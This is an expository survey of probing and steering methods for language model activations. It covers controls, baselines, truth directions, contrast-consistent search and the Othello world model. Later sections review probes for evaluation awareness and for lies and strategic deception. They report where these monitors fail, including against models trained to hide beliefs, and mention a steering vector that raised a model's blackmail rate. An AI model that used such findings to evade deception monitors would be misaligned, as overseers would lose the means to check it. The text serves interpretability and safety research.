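Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from a written chain of reasoning. The probes predict whether copying an activation into a run without written reasoning leads to the right answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes for the main layers beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, so they detect more than position.

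### How much data the probe needs

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needs 100 examples to get there and the other needs 100,000. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difference as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In the version called the online code, the sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe, which takes log₂ K bits each if there are K classes. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, use it to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

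L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i+1 | activations in block i+1)

Here p_i is the probability assigned by the probe trained on the first i blocks. For example, suppose there are 1,000 texts in two classes, and the first 100 labels are sent at one bit each. If the probe then assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9 every time, each further label adds 0.15 bits, for a total of 237 bits. If a probe for a second concept assigns 0.6 until it has been trained on 500 labels and 0.9 after that, the total is 471 bits. The final probes are equally accurate, but the first concept was easier to learn from the activations.

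Voita and Titov also used a code that directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and the two codes gave consistent results. With a larger nonlinear probe on ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real parts of speech and 91.9% for Hewitt and Liang's random tags. Under this second code, the real tags took 85 kilobits and the random ones 470, compared with about 5,100 for either without a probe. Description length thus showed a much larger difference than accuracy did, without requiring a smaller probe or less training data. The method is still in use. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), for instance, combines it with a control task to study a time-series model.

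### Baselines without the trained model

None of these measures shows whether the language model contributed anything that was not already plain from the text. One baseline is a probe trained on a model with random weights. This model has learned nothing, but its activations still contain information about which words are in the input. Voita and Titov note that ordinary probe accuracy often fails to distinguish trained models from untrained ones.

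A simpler baseline counts words without using the model. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained a probe to tell ten emotions apart, and it got 63.6% right on held-out descriptions. That was far above the 10.6% it scored with shuffled training labels, which is about chance. But a classifier using only weighted word counts scored 54.6%, and a probe on the input embeddings scored 54.5%, so the model's layers added about 9 points to the accuracy possible from vocabulary alone.

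How much activations add beyond word counts depends on the concept. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts alone reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic language and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, because such texts contain distinctive words. For sentiment, word counts reached 0.83 and a method based on activations reached 0.97. Sentiment can depend on how words combine, as in "not bad", which word counts don't capture.

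Test texts with misleading words allow a clearer comparison between probes and text-only classifiers. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for three properties of the capability that a user's request calls for, using 220 test requests written so that their wording suggests the wrong answer. The probes got all three properties right for 60% of these requests, and the text-only classifiers did so for 36 to 39%.

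Question difficulty is a subtler shortcut, since a probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may only be detecting hard questions. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes with four text-only baselines, one of which included the question's expected difficulty. For predicting correct answers from Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions, activations added at most about 3 points to the best baseline, which is within the noise. For predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, they added 7.4 points. In Llama 3.2 3B, activations added about 25 points to predictions of correctness on PopQA, another set of factual questions, so the weak Qwen result doesn't hold for every model. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that activations from early in a model's reasoning added little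 across questions once the baseline included difficulty. Those activations could still distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

Some probes remain accurate after controlling for a simple confound such as prompt length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for a probe that predicts whether a program will work before the model writes it. Prompt length alone gives an AUROC of 0.66. The probe still reaches 0.84 when the linear effect of length is removed from the activations.

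### Spurious cues and new kinds of text

A baseline covers only the shortcuts that researchers thought to include. Testing the probe on a different kind of text can expose others. This has mattered most for probes of "evaluation awareness", which aim to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test rather than ordinary use. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and real user messages, which also differ in format.

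In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained such a probe at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It classified 98.8% of benchmark questions and none of the user messages as evaluation. Devbunova then had another model rewrite user messages as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options. The probe classified 94.5% of these as evaluation. Rewriting the messages in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the benchmark template rather than the style.

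Adding training prompts that broke the link between format and label reduced the error on rewritten messages to 7.2%, but this doesn't show that the new probe detects evaluation. All the ordinary prompts, rewritten or not, came from one collection of user messages, and the conversational "evaluation" prompts came from a dialogue dataset. The probe could have learned to recognize the source, and the test can't rule this out because its prompts came from the same sources.

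The choice of prompts can determine the resulting direction even when no classifier is trained. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six ways to suggest ordinary use, then computed a mean difference for each of the 36 pairs, with the same tasks in both prompts of each pair. Two directions from the same wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. When the wordings differed, the similarity fell to 0.37, which is still far above chance, so the directions share something, but most of each direction was specific to its wording.

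Noël then scored four sizes of Qwen2.5 on a standard test of evaluation awareness. The correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.82 to +0.94, depending only on the wording of the ordinary prompts. Four models are very few for a correlation, but each wording's trend largely reappeared when Noël split the test items in half, so the trends were not random noise in the items. Two published studies disagree about whether larger models score higher, and both of their results fall within Noël's range. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a similar lack of transfer. One direction had an AUROC of 0.93 on one benchmark, but its median over four benchmarks was 0.49.

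Controlling for a cue can also remove too much. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation). The probe was 100% accurate, but its accuracy fell to chance after they removed everything linearly predictable from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the response length. However, each kind of reasoning came from its own dataset, so removing information about the source also removed information about the label. The result shows that the original 100% was uninformative, but not that the model has no representation of reasoning type. Showing that would require examples of several types from the same source.

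### The failed probe for hidden emotions

The emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues track the emotion that matters at the current point in a text. The researchers also looked for something more persistent, a direction that represents what a speaker feels even while the speaker hides it or talks about something else. They generated dialogues in five conditions, each with a preamble describing a character's emotional state, and trained a logistic regression probe to distinguish 15 emotions. On the 10% of the data they held out, the probe did far better than the 6.7% expected by chance:

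| What the speaker does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 0.71 |
| Hides the emotion | 0.76 |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 0.39 |
| Writes a story | 0.76 |
| Discusses other people | 0.83 |

Sofroniew and colleagues then ran the probe on a large collection of natural documents. The probe's activity was very low overall, and the passages where it was highest had little recognizable emotional content. They concluded that the probe may have picked up peculiarities of the generated dialogues.

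The held-out set could not have revealed this because it came from the same process as the training set, so both would share any quirk of that process. The accuracies also hint at a problem, since it would be odd for a probe of emotion to do better when the speaker is discussing other people than when the speaker is openly expressing the emotion. Running a probe over ordinary documents is an easy way to find such problems and needs no labels. This check isn't decisive, because the most active tokens can be misleading even for a sound vector and hidden emotions may be rare in the documents, but here the low activity and the unrelated passages are both evidence against the probe.

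The failure also doesn't rule out that the model represents a speaker's lasting emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the representation could be nonlinear, or that the model could store the information at earlier tokens and retrieve it through attention when needed. In the second case, a probe at the current token would miss it.

### Removing the information

Even if a probe passes all these tests, the model may not use the property the probe detects. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, uses a property by removing it from the activations and measuring how well the model still predicted words. To remove the property, they fit a linear probe, ablated the directions it used, fit another probe to what was left, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common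 class. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

A probe predicted whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Removing this information from BERT's final layer left word prediction accuracy at 94%. Removing detailed parts of speech, which a probe predicted with 90% accuracy, reduced word prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%, while the random control reduced it to 56%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage done by removal. Six properties is a small sample, and Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Still, the phrase result shows that a probe can detect information in a layer even when word prediction doesn't depend on that information there.

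The random control matters because this removal method is destructive. To remove grammatical relations between words, it deleted 738 directions from a space of 768. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and compared it with removing only one mean-difference direction per class. Without any removal, BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly:

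| Property | Repeated probes | Random control | Mean differences | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

With repeated probes, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so that experiment doesn't show whether BERT uses those two. With mean differences, targeted removal did clear damage and random removal did almost none. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the correct grammatical labels back to the model and retrained it to use them, accuracy recovered to about 97%. BERT therefore uses this information, but removing grammatical relations lowers accuracy by about 15 points, not the 87 that the original method suggested.

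A probe can also fail this kind of test when a researcher adds its direction to the activation instead of removing it. The direction from one of Kazei's probes separated refusals from wrong answers as well as any other in the study, but adding it changed the model's output the least.

### The Othello model and the wrong label

Low accuracy is as easy to misread as high accuracy, as the Othello network mentioned earlier shows. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip each other's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board, and the model learned to produce legal moves. Nonlinear probes recovered the board state from its activations much more accurately than linear probes did, which suggested that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

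Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels, from "black", "white" and "empty" to "mine", "yours" and "empty". This raised the accuracy of linear probes from 75% to over 99%, slightly higher than nonlinear probes had reached with the old labels. A linear probe on an untrained model reached about 35%.

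The labels matter so much because a linear probe can't multiply two features together, even if the model represents both perfectly along separate directions. Let a be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let p be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when a · p = 1. The four combinations of a and p are the corners of a square, and diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so no straight line can separate the black corners from the white ones. A nonlinear probe can separate them because it can in effect multiply a by p.

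The probe's 75% accuracy probably reflects almost no information about colour. On average, about half of the squares are empty during a game, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would also get about 75% right. When a probe for a concept fails or does only moderately well, the model may be representing a closely related concept that the researcher hasn't thought to label.

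Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. In 1,000 positions, they added a direction at each layer to change who owned one disc, then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the added direction to 0.10 with it, slightly better than the 0.12 from a more complicated method based on nonlinear probes. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, also learned the board layout from lists of moves, and that their learned features were very similar.

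The board directions only partly explain how the model chooses moves. From about the middle of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Changing the board directions still worked in these positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the model seems to combine the board with some simpler way of finding legal moves when few empty squares are left.

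## Truth and deception as test cases for probing

If a language model represents whether a statement is true, a researcher could compare that representation with what the model writes and catch some of its errors and lies. But a direction that separates true statements from false ones may represent something other than truth. "The city of Paris is in France" is true, but many texts also say it, a model will readily assert it, and it sounds like an encyclopedia. On statements like this, a probe for any of these properties would be as accurate as a probe for truth. "Humans use only a tenth of their brains" is a better test because it is false but many texts repeat it.

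### Contrast-consistent search

A truth probe trained on human labels learns the labelers' mistakes, and people can't label questions they can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore looked for a truth direction without using labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to the same question.

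The researcher writes each question twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activations h⁺ and h⁻. The researcher then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every h⁺ and the average "No" activation from every h⁻, so that the probe doesn't simply detect the last word. The probe uses the logistic regression formula, with a direction θ and a constant b, to turn h⁺ and h⁻ into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that "Yes" and "No" are correct.

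Training adjusts θ and b to minimize the sum of two terms, averaged over all questions:

L_consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

L_confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

For example, if p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the consistency term is 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.04. A probe that always gives 0.5 has a consistency term of 0 but a confidence term of 0.25. If it always gives 0, the confidence term is 0 but the consistency term is 1. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction stands for truth, so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the more accurate one.

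On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed accurate (82.1% before, 83.8% after). The direction therefore doesn't just track what the model will say. However, correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the unusual prompt, rather than the wrong answers in it, may have caused the drop.

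The result also depends on which activations the probe uses. Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default, but middle layers worked better in UnifiedQA and the related model T5. The 83.8% came from UnifiedQA's encoder, the part that processes the question. In its decoder, which generates the answer, the misleading prompts reduced CCS accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%.

### Why other features satisfy the loss

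*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can achieve a perfect CCS loss by predicting any yes-or-no property of a question instead of the answer. This refutes the argument for CCS that few features other than truth satisfy its consistency condition. Let f(q) be 1 if the question has the property, such as mentioning an animal, and 0 otherwise. A probe with p⁺ = f(q) and p⁻ = 1 − f(q) has a consistency term of [f − (1 − (1 − f))]² = 0. Its confidence term is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0.

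The proof doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can find such a solution in real activations. A direction that only records whether the question mentions an animal has the same value for both versions of the question, but the probe needs opposite values. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested CCS on real activations, mainly at layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla-70B, a Google DeepMind model. They took movie reviews whose sentiment CCS normally classified well and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Sentiment accuracy fell to chance (50%), and many CCS runs predicted the added word perfectly.

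A more realistic version stated what a character called Alice thought of each review. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, and almost half of the CCS runs still learned her opinion on the texts her views covered.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent. The original results fit this conclusion, since taking the top principal component of the differences between h⁺ and h⁻ was nearly as accurate as CCS (70.1% against 71.2%). On ordinary prompts, the most prominent feature often closely matches the right answer. But CCS was designed for questions without labels, where a researcher can't tell when the most prominent feature is something else.

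### True and false statements about simple facts

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used labels again, but with tightly controlled statements. Each dataset uses one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" or "x is larger than y". They chose facts that their models, three sizes of LLaMA-2, almost certainly encode, so that each false statement also contradicts information in the model.

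Marks and Tegmark used patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another, to find where the models store the truth of a statement. They gave the model a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Then they replaced single activations with those from the same prompt about Toronto, which makes the statement true, and measured how far the answer moved toward TRUE. Besides those at the city name and the prompt's final token, the activations that mattered were at the statement's last word and full stop. For LLaMA-2-13B, they read the activation at the full stop after layer 15 of 40, though a wide range of middle layers gave similar results.

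Larger models had more general truth directions. In the 7B model, statements comparing numbers clustered by surface features such as the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false "larger than" statements separated along one direction, and "smaller than" statements separated along the opposite direction. In the 70B model, both kinds of statement separated along the same direction. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, a result that shared vocabulary cannot explain.

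Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes were just detecting probable text. For the Spanish translations, a statement's truth correlated at 0.95 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it. For the negated translations, the correlation was −0.89, because a sentence like "The Spanish word 'uno' does not mean" is most likely to continue with the word that makes it false. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind, so truth directions contain more than the plausibility of the text.

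The interventions are less clear-cut. Marks and Tegmark added each direction to the activations at the end of a false Spanish translation, or subtracted it from those of a true one, and measured the gap D between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE". They scaled each direction so that adding it turned the average false training statement into the average true one, as judged by the probe. The effect of making false statements look true is

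effect = (D_false, shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model treats false statements like true ones. These are the effects in LLaMA-2-13B:

| Training statements | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities, with negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |
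| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Intervening along a direction computed from statements about cities almost completely reversed the model's judgments about Spanish words, so the model probably uses some information encoded along that direction. But a direction computed from text that was merely likely or unlikely had more than half as much effect. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability nearly coincide in the Spanish statements. Repeating the intervention on negated statements, where truth and probability diverge, would better test which one the model uses.

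### Negation and the second truth direction

A probe trained only on affirmative statements such as "The city of Hanoi is in Vietnam" often fails on statements with "not". In LLaMA-2-13B, the directions that separate true from false for affirmative and negated statements were opposite in early layers, roughly perpendicular around layer 12, and aligned in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like close association, such as that between Hanoi and Vietnam, which would be found in true affirmative statements and false negated ones.

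Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe the pattern with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation as

h = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average activation for that topic and type of statement. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both types. The direction t_P does so for affirmative statements but points from true to false for negated ones. They fit both by least squares.

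Affirmative statements thus separate along t_G + t_P, and negated ones along t_G − t_P. The dot product of these two directions is

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

so they are perpendicular when t_G and t_P are equally long. They point in broadly opposite directions when t_P is longer, and broadly the same way when t_G is longer. The changes across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B are what we would see if t_G started out shorter than t_P and ended up longer.

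The formula also explains why a probe trained only on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones. Suppose t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). With μ subtracted from every activation, a true affirmative statement is at (1, 2) and a true negated one is at (1, −2). A probe trained on affirmative statements, with the direction (1, 2), gives the true negated statement a score of 1 − 4 = −3 and labels it false. This probe misclassifies every negated statement, while a probe that uses only the first coordinate classifies them all correctly.

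Bürger and colleagues used layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread. Their detector combines t_G with a direction for whether the statement is negated. On topics left out of training, it was right 93.9% of the time, about the same as logistic regression trained on both affirmative and negated statements (94.5%). It did better than logistic regression on new kinds of text, with 75.1% accuracy compared with 70.2% on statements joined by "and" or "or".

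They also gave the model 26 role-playing scenarios, each with one version that included a reason to lie and one that didn't. In one scenario, an estate agent who needs a sale knows that the house has termites, and a buyer asks about bugs. The detector classified 95% of the 104 unambiguous replies correctly, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. This is impressive for a probe trained only on simple facts, but the test was small, and one of the researchers decided which replies were lies.

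Two directions don't capture everything that separates true statements from false ones. After Bürger and colleagues removed both from the activations, a new probe could still separate true statements about cities from false ones, but it didn't work on other topics. Such topic-specific features are a reason to train probes on many topics at once.

These studies use layers earlier than the late middle ones. Layer 12 of 32 in LLaMA3-8B, layer 15 of 40 in LLaMA-2-13B and layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla are all about 38% of the way through the model. Models may judge simple facts in earlier layers than more complicated properties. Marks and Tegmark found that the structure emerged in later layers for statements joined by "and".

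### When a truth probe would be a belief probe

According to Bürger and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023 that an earlier probe, trained on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. They concluded that the probe had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it. Their objection extends beyond negation, because many features other than truth fit the same labels. Marks and Tegmark cite them for two examples, whether a statement is commonly believed and whether it is verifiable.

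Accuracy is not enough to show that a probe detects what the model believes. If a model believes that Hanoi is in Vietnam, the signal that marks this statement as true should also mark its negation as false. The same signal should work for chemistry as well as geography, and the model should use it when answering. Accuracy can even be the wrong standard, because a probe for beliefs should reflect the model's mistakes. If the model has false beliefs, a probe that always matches the facts is detecting something else.

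The experiments on simple facts answer part of this objection. Bürger and colleagues give a specific reason for the failure on negation and identify a direction that avoids it. Transfer from numbers to Spanish words is evidence that one signal covers several topics, and the interventions are evidence that the model uses it. But Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements can't distinguish truth from what is commonly believed. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show that a truth direction can arise when true statements tend to appear near other true statements. In the small models they trained, "true" means whatever the training text says most often. In Llama-3-8B, they found the clearest separation between true and false statements at layer 11, close to the layer that Bürger and colleagues used. To tell truth from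 frequency, researchers would need many false statements that are more common in text than their corrections but that the model has the information to reject.

### Errors in the model's own answers

The statements in these datasets came from researchers. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) instead trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer is wrong. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, sentiment and common-sense reasoning.

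Orgad and colleagues' probes worked best on the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For trivia questions in Mistral-7b-instruct, the AUROC was 0.85 on those words and 0.71 at the last token of the reply. They chose the layer separately for each token position, and middle to later layers often worked best.

When tested on datasets they weren't trained on, the probes rarely beat a baseline that used only the logits of the answer tokens, a measure of the model's confidence. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Most of the probes' AUROCs on these datasets were above 0.5, but no score could fall below 0.5, because an AUROC of 0.3 was counted as 0.7 to allow for signals that reverse between tasks.

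Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific representations of truth rather than a universal one. Their study measures something different from the work showing transfer from numbers to Spanish words, so the findings need not conflict. When a model processes the claim that Chicago is in Canada, its activations can contain information that the claim is false. When it gets a sum wrong, it may have no information that the answer is wrong, only more or less confidence in it. The results are therefore strong evidence against a universal error detector, but weaker evidence against a common truth direction for facts the model has learned.

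The same probes give some evidence that models represent information about correct answers that their outputs don't reflect. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to pick one. For some questions that the model usually got wrong but occasionally got right, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points. They had trained the probe on labelled answers to the same kind of question, so some of the gain may come from the labels rather than the model.

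### Truth directions that change during a conversation

Even for one model and one set of facts, a truth direction can reverse within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a logistic regression probe on yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B. They read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No" and summarized how well the probe separated the answers with

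margin = Σ_i [score(q_i, correct answer) − score(q_i, wrong answer)]

The margin is positive when correct answers score higher overall and negative when the probe has them the wrong way round.

A probe cleanly separated true from false answers to new science questions until Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The margin then became negative, meaning that the probe scored false answers above true ones. A probe for ethical questions reversed in the same way. Such a probe may have learned which answer is appropriate to give, which in ordinary conversations is usually the true one.

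To get a more robust direction, researchers included opposite-day prompts in the training data, labelled by what was factually true. They then replayed one conversation in which a model comes to claim it is conscious, and another in which it describes the power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. These reversals appeared as soon as the probes could reliably detect factuality, about a third of the way through the network, and persisted through the later layers.

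The conversation also changed the model's answers. It got 77.8% of the chakra questions right without the conversation and none right after it, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed an argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the direction reversed each time the speaker changed. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect.

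Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change in what the model knows, and the quick reversals in the argument support that interpretation. On this reading, the direction tracks something like "true according to the character now speaking". The study covers only a few conversations, and questions about whether a model is conscious are a debatable test of factuality, though the chakra questions don't have that problem. The effect was weaker in the 12B model and small in the 4B model. If the trend continues, a fixed truth direction would be least reliable in the larger models that most need monitoring.

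### Probes for deception

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker has reason to know that it is false. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains lie detectors for four models on the dataset *Liars' Bench*. For lies told on instruction, the dataset counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. The model probably had the right information in these cases, but a probe can also detect the instruction to deceive, since it is in the prompt.

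*Rift* (2026) trains a probe on honest and dishonest answers about 12 facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, at a depth of 0.7. Probes trained on one subject (geography, science or history) had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two. According to the paper, the probe may have learned the template that produced the lies. Transfer between subjects can't rule this out, because all three share the template.

Strategic deception, in which a model misleads someone to achieve a goal, is closer to what researchers want to detect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes for it in 2025. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes their results as strong in several settings but not yet robust. Later work has not settled on one layer. *Telling FIBS* (2026), for instance, fits a separate linear probe at each of six layers, from 0.3 to 0.9 of the model's depth.

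A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor detector, because most of what a monitor reads is honest. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on records of AI agents at work, using layer 27 of GLM-4.7-Flash. The AUROC for falsification was 0.979. When the threshold was set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification, but at 1% it caught only 18.9%. Even at 1% per turn, an honest record of 20 turns would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm if the turns were independent.

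The agents in that test were Gemini models, and GLM only read what they had written. The probe therefore detected that GLM represented the text as deceptive. This is useful for monitoring, but the probe can't have detected an intention to deceive in the Gemini models.

Role-play can also cause lie detectors to fail. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight published probes on them. Many failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. This comparison is the most informative because a probe can't succeed just by detecting which character is speaking. The researchers, including Bürger, who had proposed the two truth directions, describe current lie detectors as "far from reliable".

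The hardest cases are models that believe one thing and consistently say another. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) trained 13 reasoning models to hide particular beliefs and used their written reasoning to check that they still held those beliefs. It compared two activation probes with a classifier based on output probabilities and a language model that read the reasoning. In a test of 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, where prompts induced the lies, all four detectors generally did better on more capable models. Both probes and the probability classifier did much worse on the 13 models trained to hide beliefs.

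Only the detector that read the reasoning remained strong, with an accuracy of 82% when lies and honest answers count equally. It did well partly because Cooney kept models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. The drop in the probes' accuracy is harder to dismiss, because these models demonstrably had the relevant information and probes that worked on prompted lies still missed much of the deception.

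## What happens when a concept direction is added or removed

Researchers also change the activations while the model runs to learn what a direction does, because probing can't show this. In one test, adding a single vector more than tripled the rate at which a model resorted to blackmail. But adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change the output somehow, so how much such a result means depends on the vector's size and the choice of controls.

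### Adding, removing and swapping

Two studies from 2023 are the usual starting points for steering. *Inference-Time Intervention*, by Li, Patel and colleagues, shifted the outputs of selected attention heads along directions associated with truthful answers. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, introduced activation addition, which subtracts the activations on one prompt from those on another, such as "Hate" from "Love", and adds the result to the residual stream.

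If v is a direction of length 1 and ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, steering at strength a gives

h′ = h + a‖h‖v

In the earlier sadness example, h = (2, 1, 2) has length 3 and v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). A strength of 0.5 adds 0.5‖h‖v = 1.5v, which gives (2.9, 1, 3.2) and raises the projection from 2.8 to 4.3. Sofroniew and colleagues replace ‖h‖ with the average length of activations at that layer over a large dataset, so the same vector is added at every token.

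Ablation removes however much of the direction is there:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

However, a projection of zero doesn't always mean that the concept is absent. The cheerful text in the same example had a projection of 0.4, so ablation would make the sad text look more cheerful than the cheerful one. One remedy is to set the projection to its average m over ordinary text instead of to zero:

h′ = h − (h · v − m)v

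A third operation swaps two concepts. Researchers use it with the Jacobian lens, a corrected version of the logit lens that gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. As *J-Comm* (2026) points out, these directions are generally not perpendicular, so a dot product with one of them also picks up some of the other. The swap therefore starts by finding the weights c with which the two directions, placed side by side in a matrix V, best reproduce h:

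c = (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀh

Exchanging the two entries of c gives c′, and the new activation is

h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

*Jacobian Lens Playground*, an online demonstration, uses this swap, which changes the activation only within the plane of the two directions. Suppose the directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is h = (2, 0, 5). It contains 2 units of the first direction and none of the second, even though its dot product with the second is 1.2. The swap gives (1.2, 1.6, 5), which contains 2 units of the second direction and none of the first. Exchanging the dot products, 2 and 1.2, instead would give (1.68, 0.64, 5), which still contains more of the first direction than of the second.

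### The size and place of the change

A strength of 0.05 changes the activation as a whole only slightly. If v is perpendicular to h, it turns the activation by about 3 degrees, while a strength of 0.5 turns it by 27 degrees and makes it 12% longer. But in 1,600 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically only 1/40 of its length, or 0.025, so a strength of 0.05 is twice the usual amount along that direction. Activations vary more along a concept direction than along a random one, so the best comparison is with the range of projections on real text. Marks and Tegmark made this kind of comparison for truth when they scaled their vectors to the distance between the average false statement and the average true one.

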